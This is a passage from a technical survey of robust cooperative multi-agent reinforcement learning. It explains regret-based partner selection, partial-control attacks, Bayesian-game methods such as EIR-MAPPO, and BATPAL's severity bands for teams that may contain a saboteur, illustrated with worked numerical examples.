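
Lauffer and colleagues found that hiding the partner's identity was not enough to prevent sabotage. In the small kitchen, which offered little room for real variety, CoMeDi's agents scored 220 with their own partners but 2 with others, whom they sabotaged by standing in front of the plate dispenser. Agents trained with RPG scored 240 with both.

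### Regret instead of reward

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, keep a fixed pool of training partners and let an imaginary player, nature, decide how often each one appears. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without any agreement in advance. If $U(\pi, \sigma)$ is what policy $\pi$ earns with partner $\sigma$, and $\beta(\sigma)$ is the probability of meeting that partner, nature can work against the defender in two ways:

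$$\max_\pi \min_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\pi \max_\beta \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma) \Big[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma)\Big]$$

The left objective uses reward, and the right uses regret. The algorithm alternates between improving the defender's policy and shifting probability towards the partners that the defender handles worst.

In the two-door task, the pool now contains one partner that pushes left, one that pushes right and one that never pushes.

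| Defender's policy | Partner pushes left | Partner pushes right | Partner never pushes | Lowest reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best possible with that partner | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |

If nature minimises reward, it can always choose the partner that never pushes. All three policies then earn 0, and the defender learns nothing. If nature maximises regret, it gains nothing by choosing this partner, because no defender could have earned more with it. Nature then chooses between the other two partners, and the defender learns to try both doors.

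However, a policy with low regret can still earn very little. Suppose there is one door again, but an agent can also do a small job alone for a reward of 0.3. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret pushes the door 70% of the time. It earns 0.79 with a loyal partner and 0.09 with one that never pushes, so its regret is 0.21 in both cases. Always doing the small job would earn 0.3 with either partner, so a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum should prefer it, even though it gives up most of the benefit of loyal teammates.

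Villin and colleagues first tested both objectives in three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is small enough for exact calculation, though it is not a team game. Under the reward objective, nature chose only an opponent that always defects. The resulting policy had the highest worst-case reward, 3.00 compared with 2.26 for the regret objective. However, its worst regret was 9.00 compared with 3.79, because it had never learned how to respond to cooperation.

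The main test used two Overcooked kitchens, ten training partners and ten different test partners. The partners varied in how much they valued others' rewards and how strongly they avoided penalties. The scores below are for the test partners.

| How training chose partners | Average score | Lowest score | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| To minimise reward | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| To maximise regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
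| All equally often | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of the defender only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Both worst-case methods did better than training with each partner equally often, even on average. They also learned faster, possibly because a changing mix of partners acts like a curriculum. Surprisingly, the reward version matched or beat the regret version on both scores, though the difference in regret was within the noise. Villin and colleagues suggest their regret estimates may have been poor, because calculating regret requires the best possible score with each partner, which they could only approximate by training.

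The choice of partners also removed regret's main advantage. Villin and colleagues assume that the defender's behaviour affects the score with every partner, and they selected partners that were at least somewhat cooperative. The pool therefore had no hopeless partners that could dominate the reward version's training. The results are good evidence about awkward teammates but provide little evidence about traitors.

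Their guarantee for new partners doesn't fill this gap. If each new partner's action probabilities differ by less than $\epsilon$ in total from those of some training partner, the worst-case reward can fall by at most $\epsilon T^2 r_{\max}/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, $\epsilon$ was 0.5, $T$ was 3 and $r_{\max}$ was 5, so the reward could fall by up to 11.25 from a starting value of 3.00. A traitor would differ much more from the training partners, and most tasks are far longer, both of which loosen the bound further.

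**Regret with generated partners.** A fixed pool of partners limits the amount of sabotage, but maximising regret is less safe when an algorithm generates the partners. For example, a partner might push the door only after a secret knock. It earns 1 with a defender that knows the knock and 0 with any other, so it creates the maximum possible regret. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where either player could sabotage the team and end the game at once. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to sabotage it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations.

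The ROTATE method measures regret from every situation that arises during training, and also rewards the partner for leaving some way to do well from each one. This cut the probability of sabotage to nearly zero. ROTATE also had the best average score with unfamiliar partners in five of six foraging and cooking tasks. RPG's rationality condition, by contrast, lets a partner that is ideal for one teammate sabotage situations which that teammate never reaches.

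### Partial control

Another option is to let the attacker do anything, but only some of the time. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider a defender $\nu$ whose partner or opponent $\alpha$ comes under partial control:

$$\min_{\tilde{\pi}_\alpha} V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha), \qquad \pi_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat{\pi}_\alpha(\cdot \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde{\pi}_\alpha(\cdot \mid s)$$

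Here $V$ is the defender's expected return, $\hat{\pi}_\alpha$ is the other agent's normal policy, and $\tilde{\pi}_\alpha$ is the attacker's policy. This is the mixture from the PR-MDP, except that the attacker interferes with another agent's actions instead of the defender's. Liu and colleagues' "attack budget" $\epsilon$ is a probability, whereas ROMANCE's budget limits the number of overrides.

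In the one-door task, a teammate that normally pushes still does so with probability $1-\epsilon$. The defender's expected reward is $p(1-\epsilon)$, so pushing increases it for any $\epsilon$ below 1. But if the agents can try repeatedly, the defender learns that the door will open if it keeps pushing. A traitor with full control could exploit this by never pushing.

Overfitting to one attacker is a risk here too. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), repeating the attack on a retrained victim found another weakness. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that does best against the most damaging attacker with a given $\epsilon$. Their algorithm finds the attacker's best response before each small change to the defender's policy, much as in Zhang and colleagues' work on linear systems. A version that needs less computation trains both at once but lets the attacker learn much faster.

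Liu and colleagues proved that the defender's worst-case performance, averaged over training, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. The proof requires policies stored as tables and an environment that is not too hard to explore. It also covers only one learning defender and takes $\epsilon$ and the other agent's normal policy as given. A team of neural networks that learn together satisfies few of these conditions.

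A second result bounds the damage to a defender that has not trained against the attack. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack can lower the return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this bound is 4,000, although the return cannot exceed 100. At this $\gamma$, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

**Guessing the degree of control.** The experiments used a simple form of poker and simulated sumo wrestling, so the attacker controlled an opponent. In the wrestling test, Liu and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ in training and in the attack. The attacker's score is its share of wins plus half its share of draws, so a lower score is better for the defender.

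| Defender's training | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.3$ | Attack with $\epsilon = 0.7$ | Attack with $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| $\epsilon = 0.7$ | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Even a wrong guess was much better than no defence, and guessing too low was worse than guessing too high. These results may not carry over to teamwork. A wrestler can still learn to beat a fully hostile opponent, but in the one-door task the defender learns nothing from training with $\epsilon = 1$.

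Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, replace the fixed probability with a penalty. Agent $i$ trains to maximise

$$\min_{\tilde{\pi}} \; U_i(\pi_i, \tilde{\pi}) + \frac{1}{\tau} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_{-i}\big)$$

where $\tilde{\pi}$ is an imagined version of the partner and $\pi_{-i}$ is the real one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence makes the imagined partner pay for departing from the real partner's behaviour, and a larger $\tau$ makes this cheaper. If the real partner pushes the door 90% of the time and the defender always pushes, the imagined partner pushes 77% of the time for $\tau = 1$ and 6% for $\tau = 5$. But if the real partner always pushes, the penalty for refusing is infinite, so no value of $\tau$ prepares the defender for a refusal. Training therefore needs partners that act somewhat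 randomly, and Qu and colleagues reward randomness for every agent.

In a kitchen task where each movement reduced the reward, ordinary training led one agent to stand idle and leave the work to the other. The penalty method made both agents work, because relying on the other had become risky, and this raised the score even with familiar partners. In a game of tag, the method slightly lowered the score with familiar partners but worked much better with new ones. Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. In the largest gain among pairs of models that had trained separately, the share of problems both models answered correctly rose from 71% to 85%.

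These partners were unfamiliar or unreliable, but none tried to make the team fail. Qu and colleagues used $\tau = 10$ in three of the tasks and $\tau = 0.01$ in four-player Hanabi, so a designer who expects a traitor would have to tune $\tau$ for each task.

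## Hidden teammate types and the Bayesian game

All of these methods keep a saboteur from ruining training by limiting what it may do. But agents can also learn to cooperate alongside a saboteur with full power if it appears in only some episodes. In the one-door task, a defender that meets a saboteur in one episode out of ten earns 0.9 on average by always pushing and nothing by standing still, so it learns to push. After deployment, each agent has to work out from its teammates' behaviour whether any of them is a saboteur. Game theorists model this uncertainty as a Bayesian game.

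### Types drawn by nature

Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* begins with the infinite regress of beliefs that arises when players know too little about one another. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

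Harsanyi replaced this endless chain with a lottery. Before play begins, an imaginary player called nature draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player learns only its own type, which stands for whatever is private to that player, such as its costs or what it knows about its rival. The players are then uncertain only about the result of a random draw, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

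The distribution that everyone knows is called the common prior. Brown University's course notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) describe it as a strong assumption. For a team with a possible traitor, it has the advantage of preventing loyal agents from making contradictory assumptions about one another, which they do in M3DDPG.

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) distinguishes three ways for a player to calculate its expected reward. The ex ante value averages over everyone's types, before the player knows any of them. The ex interim value assumes the player knows only its own type, and the ex post value assumes it knows everyone's.

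### The type vector and action replacement

Li and colleagues' *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* applies Harsanyi's idea to teams. It defines the Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP (BARDec-POMDP), which extends the ordinary Dec-POMDP.

The first is a type vector $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$ with one entry for each agent, 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. In a team of four, $\theta = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ means the third agent is adversarial. Nature draws $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$ at the start of the episode, and it stays the same until the end.

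The second is a rule for replacing actions. Every agent picks an action $a_i$ with its normal policy, but the action it carries out is

$$\bar{a}_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } \theta_i = 0 \\ \hat{a}_i \sim \hat{\pi}_i(\cdot \mid H_i, \theta) & \text{if } \theta_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $H_i$ is the agent's history and $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the adversarial policy. The next state and the reward depend only on the actions carried out. The traitor acts at the same time as its teammates and on its own history, but it knows the type vector, which the loyal agents have to guess.

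The replacement rule resembles the one in the PR-MDP, which Li and colleagues cite as an inspiration. But nature draws once per episode instead of at every step, so an agent benefits from learning which teammate is adversarial.

Different priors reproduce older models. Putting all the probability on the vector of zeros gives an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Li and colleagues equate M3DDPG and ROMAX with the vector of ones, but in their own experiments at most one entry is 1.

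### Ex ante and ex interim equilibria

Let $V_\theta(s)$ be the team's expected return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. An ex ante equilibrium weights the types by the prior:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid H, \theta)} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

An ex interim equilibrium weights them by the belief $b$ that the agent has formed from its history:

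$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H, b)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid H, \theta)} V_\theta(s)\Big], \qquad b(\theta) = p(\theta \mid H) \propto p(\theta)\,\Pr(H \mid \theta)$$

In both cases the minimum is inside the average, so each possible traitor does as much damage as it can, but the loyal agents weight that damage by the traitor's probability. Bayes' rule, on the right, raises the probability of types that would have made the observed history more likely. Li and colleagues use "ex interim" a little differently from the textbook, since the private information here is an agent's growing record of observations.

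Both equilibria exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, but the agents may have to randomise. In one test environment, a matrix game, two agents choose between two actions for 100 rounds. In one state they earn a reward by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. A hostile partner can spoil any choice it can predict, but against a random choice it fails half the time. The researchers therefore advise against building their method on MADDPG, whose policies are deterministic.

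### A ten-round example

A small calculation shows what an agent can gain by watching its partner. In each of ten rounds, the agent works either with its partner or alone. Joint work earns a reward of 10 with an honest partner and 0 if the partner sabotages it. Working alone always earns 4. One partner in ten is a saboteur.

| Rule | Honest partner | Worst saboteur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work jointly | 100 | 0 | 90 |
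| Always work alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Work jointly until the first failure | 100 | 36 | 93.6 |

If a saboteur strikes in the first round, an agent that follows the last rule earns 0 in that round and 4 in each of the other nine. A saboteur that waits does less damage, because the team earns 10 instead of 4 in each round the saboteur helps. If it helps for $k$ rounds before it strikes, the team's total is $36 + 6k$.

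Here a single failure proves that the partner is a saboteur. Suppose instead that honest partners also fail 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure in the first round raises the belief that the partner is a saboteur from 0.10 to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

assuming that a saboteur always fails. Another round of joint work would now pay only about 2.9 on average, less than the 4 from working alone. Yet the agent should still try once more. A success would show that the partner is honest, with eight profitable rounds left. Trying again and giving up after a second failure is worth about 48 over the remaining nine rounds, while working alone is worth 36. After two failures in a row, the belief is 0.98 and further trials no longer pay.

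Honest mistakes also change which rule is best.

| Rule, with 5% honest failures | Honest partner | Worst saboteur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work jointly | 95 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Always work alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stop at the first failure | 84.1 | 36 | 79.3 |
| Stop at the second failure | 93.6 | 32 | 87.5 |

The rule that was best without mistakes now does worse than always working jointly, because it often abandons honest partners. Waiting for a second failure loses only four points against the worst saboteur and gives the highest average. If the prior probability of a saboteur were below about 4%, always working jointly would have the highest average of the four rules.

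### The robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation

A real task has too many histories for such a calculation, so an algorithm has to learn the value of each action under a belief. An older method, Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination, does this for unfamiliar partners. It assumes that each type follows a known policy, and weights the predicted rewards by the belief over types.

Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, dropped the assumption of a known policy for each type. In their main example, a self-driving car has to cross an intersection without knowing how large a gap other drivers will want. They divide the possible gaps into ranges and make each range a type. The planner assumes the worst behaviour within each range, then averages over the ranges according to its belief:

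$$\sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid H)\; \min_{a_{-i}} Q(H, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where the minimum covers only the actions that fit type $\theta$. With a single type that covers every behaviour, this would be ordinary minimax planning, and more types make the planner less cautious. In simulated crossing and lane-changing tasks, it performed as well as a planner that knew the other drivers' true behaviour.

Li and colleagues bring a similar mixture of average and worst case to a whole team that learns together. Their robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation gives the value of the actions $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ that the agents actually carry out:

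$$Q_i(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}, b_i) = R(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) + \gamma \max_{\pi} \min_{\hat{\pi}} \sum_{s'} T(s, \bar{\mathbf{a}}, s') \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid H'_i) \sum_{\bar{\mathbf{a}}'} \bar{\pi}(\bar{\mathbf{a}}' \mid H', b', \theta)\, Q_i(s', \bar{\mathbf{a}}', b'_i)$$

To apply it, the algorithm takes the reward and moves to a possible next state $s'$. It extends the history to $H'$ and updates the belief to $b'$. For each type vector, it computes the next joint action from the mixed policy $\bar{\pi}$, in which loyal agents follow $\pi$ and any traitor follows $\hat{\pi}$. It averages the resulting values over the type vectors, weighted by $b'$.

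Suppose the next state is worth 10 with a loyal teammate and 2 with a traitor that takes the most harmful action available. An agent that puts the chance of a traitor at 25% values the state at $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$. The exact minimum in M3DDPG's target would be at most 2, whatever the agent had seen.

Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution. Each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so different starting points lead to the same values. The proof assumes exact belief updates and finite sets of states, actions and beliefs, and it does not cover neural networks.

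### How EIR-MAPPO learns beliefs and policies

Ex interim robust MAPPO (EIR-MAPPO) puts this into practice. To apply Bayes' rule exactly, an agent would need to know how each teammate behaves under each type, but it has no access to their policies after deployment. EIR-MAPPO so approximates the agent's belief about those types with a recurrent neural network, which reads one observation at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier ones.

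The simulator drew the types itself, so it can supply the right answers during training. For each agent, the belief network learns by minimising

$$-\theta \log p_\xi(\theta = 1 \mid H_i) - (1-\theta)\log\big(1 - p_\xi(\theta = 1 \mid H_i)\big)$$

where $\xi$ stands for the network's parameters and $\theta$ is the true label of the teammate in question. If that teammate is a traitor, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30. The lowest average cost comes from reporting the true probability for each history. However, that probability depends on how often traitors appear in training and how they behave there. A network that has only met deserters may not recognise a traitor that stays and obstructs.

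A training round has three stages:

1. The algorithm draws the types. Half of the episodes have no traitor, and in the other half each agent is equally likely to be one.
2. Each loyal agent acts on its observation and its current belief, and the adversary's network controls the traitor.
3. The algorithm updates the adversary. In every fifth or tenth round, depending on the task, it also updates the loyal agents, the critic and the belief network.

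The factor $(1-\theta_i)$ in the loyal agents' policy gradient stops them learning from actions that the adversary chose for them, and a factor $\theta_i$ in the adversary's gradient stops it learning from actions that the loyal agents chose.

The adversary learns faster so that the loyal agents prepare for its best response rather than for an old attack they have already beaten. Liu and colleagues used the same principle for partial control. Li and colleagues first gave the adversary a higher learning rate, but this could make training unstable in the matrix game, so they kept the rates equal and updated the adversary more often.

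They also prove that policy updates on two timescales converge to an ex interim equilibrium with probability 1, under demanding conditions. Training must visit every combination of state, action and type infinitely often, and a stable equilibrium must exist that attracts the learning process from any starting point. The ratio of the defenders' learning speed to the adversary's must also fall towards zero. The experiments used constant learning rates and a constant ratio of 5 or 10 to 1, so the theorem supports the algorithm's design but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run.

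### Results in three environments

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in the matrix game, in Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and on the StarCraft map 4m vs 3m. They trained five teams per method from different random seeds, froze them, and then trained a new adversary against each member in turn, for $5 \times N$ attacks.

| Environment | Team size $N$ | Attacks per method | Highest reward possible under attack | Average gain over baselines, all disturbances |
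|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 2 | 10 | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| StarCraft, 4m vs 3m | 4 | 20 | 20 | 25.45% |

EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest possible reward against these trained adversaries in all three environments. It did about as well as a version that knew the true types, and when there was no attack it cooperated as well as plain MAPPO. However, the twenty attacks in the larger tasks involve only five separately trained teams, so they are not independent tests.

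The gains in the last column also cover milder or unfamiliar disturbances: an agent that acted at random, three levels of misleading noise in one agent's observations, and adversaries that had trained against a different method's team. EIR-MAPPO coped well with noisy observations even though it had never trained with them. The researchers explain that noise harms the team only by changing what the affected agent does, so that agent looks like a faulty teammate. RMAAC, a method designed for noisy observations, failed against hostile actions. In the matrix game, other methods sometimes scored higher by luck, because a fixed choice can happen to suit a particular partner.

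The replays help explain the larger gain in StarCraft. Under attack, plain MAPPO teams lacked two basic skills: retreating out of range when damaged and concentrating fire on one enemy. A team of four loyal units can beat three enemies without either skill. EIR-MAPPO teams spent half their training in the harder battle and learned both, so wounded units fell back while a healthy one moved forward to shield them. Part of their advantage over plain MAPPO may therefore come from training in a harder battle.

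EAR-MAPPO is a more useful comparison because this ex ante version also trains with adversaries but has no belief network. Its agents sometimes retreated well but split their fire between two enemies. They also treated an advancing traitor as help and left a damaged ally exposed.

The comparison with M3DDPG is less informative. M3DDPG needs continuous actions, so Li and colleagues applied its shifts to action probabilities instead, using the largest shift that still allowed full cooperation. M3DDPG also builds on MADDPG, which does worse than MAPPO on many tasks even without an attacker.

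In foraging, the researchers turned collisions off, so a traitor could not block its teammates. In StarCraft, units cannot fire on their allies. A traitor in either task therefore does damage mostly by withholding help and misleading the others.

### What the belief input adds

Ex ante and ex interim play differ less than one might expect from the two formulas. "Work jointly until the first failure" is a complete plan that an agent can choose before the first round. Its ex ante value of 93.6 is the highest of the three rules in the first table, and it also prescribes the best action after a failure.

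This holds in general. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that if an action is best after a signal arrives, it is also the best advance plan for that signal. The notes from Brown University contain a short proof that ex ante and interim equilibria coincide. Both concern a player's knowledge of its own type, but the same reasoning applies to anything an agent observes. For the histories $H$ that can arise by a given step, the value of what follows is

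$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[V_\theta\big] = \sum_{H} \Pr(H)\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\big[V_\theta \mid H\big]$$

The left side uses the prior and the right side uses the belief. If a policy were suboptimal after some history that occurs with positive probability, improving it there would raise the term for that history and leave the others unchanged, so the total would rise. A policy that is optimal under the prior is therefore also optimal under the belief after every history it can reach, provided it can respond to its history and the other players' policies stay fixed.

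Li and colleagues' two equilibria differ because their ex ante agent keeps applying the original prior after every history. In the ten-round example, such an agent would still put the chance of a saboteur at 10% after nine failures, and would value another joint round at 9. Their agent ignores evidence by definition, but ordinary training on episodes drawn from the prior does not force an agent to do so. A recurrent policy could learn to abandon a saboteur without calculating a belief, because abandoning it raises the policy's average reward.

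The belief input can still help in practice. Learning from reward is slow, since an agent has to discover through trial and error that a certain pattern of behaviour predicts trouble. The belief network is trained on labels that identify the traitor at every step. A designer can also inspect the belief to see which teammate an agent distrusts.

The experiments do not separate these benefits from the benefit of having memory. The published settings list a feedforward actor for both EIR-MAPPO and EAR-MAPPO, and a recurrent network only for the beliefs. If EAR-MAPPO's policy had no memory of its own, removing the belief network also removed the agent's ability to remember what its teammates had done. A fairer comparison would give EAR-MAPPO a recurrent actor of similar size. Another version could also train that actor to predict the types, without feeding the predictions back to it.

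Exact ex interim play could in principle do better after histories that have zero probability in equilibrium, because the ex ante objective doesn't constrain play after them. Bayes' rule doesn't define beliefs after such histories either, and a belief network's training data contains no examples of them.

### Slow evidence and mimics

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one, meaning that it does at least as well for every type. The proof assumes a finite number of types, each with a nonzero prior probability. As evidence accumulates, the belief settles on the true type, and a policy that is optimal for that type cannot do worse than any other. They add that the relation between the two policies' expected values is still unknown.

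Episodes are short, and the early steps often matter most. A StarCraft unit that dies while its teammates are still working out who the traitor is does not come back. In StarCraft, EIR-MAPPO was trained with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one. Dominance that begins late in an episode may therefore have little effect on the episode's total value. The good test results are better evidence that the method can identify a traitor in time, or act well without identifying one.

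The proof also depends on behaviour that reveals the types, a condition the proposition does not state. If a traitor acts exactly as a loyal agent would, every history is equally likely under both types and the belief stays at the prior. In the simplest case, the omission does no harm, because such a traitor does the same work as a loyal agent.

A partial mimic can do some damage without attracting much suspicion. In the version of the ten-round example with honest mistakes, a saboteur might fail 10% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest teammate. Each failure doubles the odds that the partner is a saboteur, but each success lowers them by about 5%, so ten rounds are rarely enough to identify it. The agent loses little by not knowing, because joint work with this partner still averages 9 per round and would remain better than working alone until the failure rate reached 60%.

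This reassurance depends on every round being worth the same. If joint work in the tenth round were worth 100, a saboteur could build trust by helping in the first nine rounds, while little was at stake, and then sabotage the tenth. Robots that lift a heavy load together face the same risk, because one of them could cooperate until the load is at the top and then let go.

### The prior, a single traitor and fixed types

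An agent's suspicion also depends on the prior it trained with. Suppose a teammate behaves in a way that is ten times as likely from a traitor as from a loyal agent. An agent with a 50% prior that the teammate is a traitor would raise that belief to 91%. If traitors occur in only 1% of episodes, the correct belief is 9%. EIR-MAPPO trains with a traitor in half of its episodes, which gives agents plenty of practice with traitors but could make a deployed team too quick to distrust a loyal teammate that makes mistakes.

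An intruder can also influence which types occur. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study this in games between opposing teams, where one side searches for a flag whose location only the other side knows. A search plan designed for two locations with probabilities of 60% and 40% may fail if the defenders tend to choose the less likely one. They instead minimise the largest regret over all locations that are not rare under the original prior. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results across locations than a Bayesian equilibrium.

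A hijacker who picks the most valuable robot poses the same problem for a team. Li and colleagues allow the attacker to choose its victim, but they train with all victims equally likely and report averages over them. A high average could hide one member whose capture does much more damage. Villin and colleagues train against the least favourable prior over their pool of partners. Doing the same here would guard against this problem, although it could make the team more cautious when everyone is loyal.

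Assuming a single traitor simplifies inference, because few type vectors are possible and finding the traitor clears everyone else. With two traitors, one could betray the team openly while the other gained its trust. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) allows a hidden coalition, but simplifies the problem by having one central policy choose the whole team's actions. If the coalition can see the planned actions before replacing them, the problem becomes a robust Markov decision process. EIR-MAPPO also limits the types to loyal agents and traitors that try to minimize the reward, whereas Kazari and Dán's BATPAL allows adversaries with other goals.

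Fixed types poorly describe a robot that an intruder takes over halfway through a task. In the ten-round example with honest mistakes, the agent assumes that a saboteur always fails. One success therefore reduces the belief in a saboteur to zero, and no later failure can raise it. If an intruder captured the partner after round five, the agent would attribute every later failure to honest mistakes and keep working jointly without benefit.

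Li and colleagues regard attackers that come and go as a straightforward extension of their model. In the example, adding a 1% chance of capture before each round is enough. After a run of successes, one failure would raise the belief to 17%, and a second in a row would raise it to 81%.

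## Adversaries whose goals are unknown

Every traitor in EIR-MAPPO tries to minimise the team's reward, but many bad teammates have other aims. An intruder might take over a warehouse robot to film the shelves, without caring whether parcels get delivered, and a robot with a broken sensor isn't trying to do harm. Kazari and Dán designed BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning) to prepare a team for an adversary whose goal is unknown.

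In their model, a teammate's type is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the reward function it pursues. An agent of type 0 maximises the team's reward, an agent of type 1 minimises it, and the numbers in between stand for other goals. As in EIR-MAPPO, at most one agent is adversarial. Let $V(\pi, \rho)$ be the team's expected return when the loyal agents follow $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\rho$. Kazari and Dán look for the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret:

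$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,\theta)}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \rho^{v,\theta}) - V(\pi, \rho^{v,\theta})\Big]$$

where $\rho^{v,\theta}$ is the policy of an adversary of type $\theta$ that controls agent $v$. This is the usual regret, averaged over the prior on victims and types.

### Why the worst case is not enough

In the earlier example, a heavy door opens only if two agents push, for a reward of 1, while an agent that works alone earns 0.3. The worst teammate never pushes, so an agent that prepares for it always works alone. If the real teammate is only unreliable and pushes 90% of the time, pushing would earn 0.9 on average. The cautious agent earns its guaranteed 0.3, so its regret is 0.6.

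In theory, an adversary with unusual goals can't push the reward below the minimax guarantee. Kazari and Dán point out that it may do so in practice, because training may find an attacker that is only locally the worst, and agents may overfit to that attacker. Both problems are familiar from work on single robots.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) studies the same problem for single robots whose observations an attacker falsifies. Training produces a small set of policies, and after deployment the robot shifts towards those that have earned the most reward in recent episodes. On HalfCheetah without an attack, the method scored 7095, compared with 6289 for the best of three worst-case methods. However, finding the best policy for a new attacker took up to 800 episodes, and a team may meet a given traitor only once. BATPAL's agents adapt within an episode by forming a belief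 about the adversary.

### Severity against a reference team

A team can't train against every possible goal, so BATPAL groups adversaries by how much harm they do. The measurement needs a fixed yardstick. Kazari and Dán first train an ordinary cooperative team with policy $\pi_0$, which they call the reference policy, and then freeze it. Let $V_{\max}$ be its return when everyone cooperates, and $V^v_{\min}$ its return when the most harmful possible adversary controls agent $v$. The severity of an adversarial policy $\rho$ is

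$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\pi_0, \rho)}{V_{\max} - V^v_{\min}}$$

If the reference team earns 100 undisturbed, 20 under the worst attack and 60 with the adversary in question, the severity is $(100-60)/(100-20) = 0.5$.

BATPAL cuts the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bands. An adversary belongs to band $k$ if its severity is above $(k-1)/K$ and at most $k/K$. With four bands, the example looks like this:

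| Band | Severity | Reference team's reward | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0, up to 0.25 | 80 to just under 100 | 20 |
| 2 | Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 60 to just under 80 | 40 |
| 3 | Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 40 to just under 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Above 0.75, up to 1 | 20 to just under 40 | 80 |

An adversary with severity 0.5 is therefore at the top of band 2. A discrete type now consists of a victim and a band, so a team of five with four bands has 20 adversarial types, plus the case in which everyone is loyal.

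If the agents can see the full state, every severity band contains an adversary, because mixing the worst attack with the victim's normal behaviour gives an adversary whose severity moves smoothly from 0 to 1 as the attack's share grows.

Kazari and Dán argue that adversaries in distant bands must also behave differently, which would let teammates tell them apart. They prove that if two adversaries leave the reference team with average rewards per step that differ by $\delta$, on a scale from −1 to 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action choices is at least $\delta^2/2$. This bound is weak, because for $\delta = 0.1$ it guarantees a divergence of only 0.005, about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time.

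In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) trained agents to predict their teammates' actions and raise an alarm when a teammate acted too strangely. In StarCraft and predator-prey, attackers had to do less harm to escape notice. In foraging, however, one attacker did as much harm as the most damaging one but set off the alarm in only about 20% of episodes. Equally harmful attackers can therefore differ greatly in how easily teammates notice them.

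### The regret bound

The last column of the table comes from a result about a policy $\pi^*_z$ that does best against the worst adversary in one band $k$, for one victim $v$. Against any adversary in that band,

$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{k}{K}\,\big(V_{\max} - V^v_{\min}\big)$$

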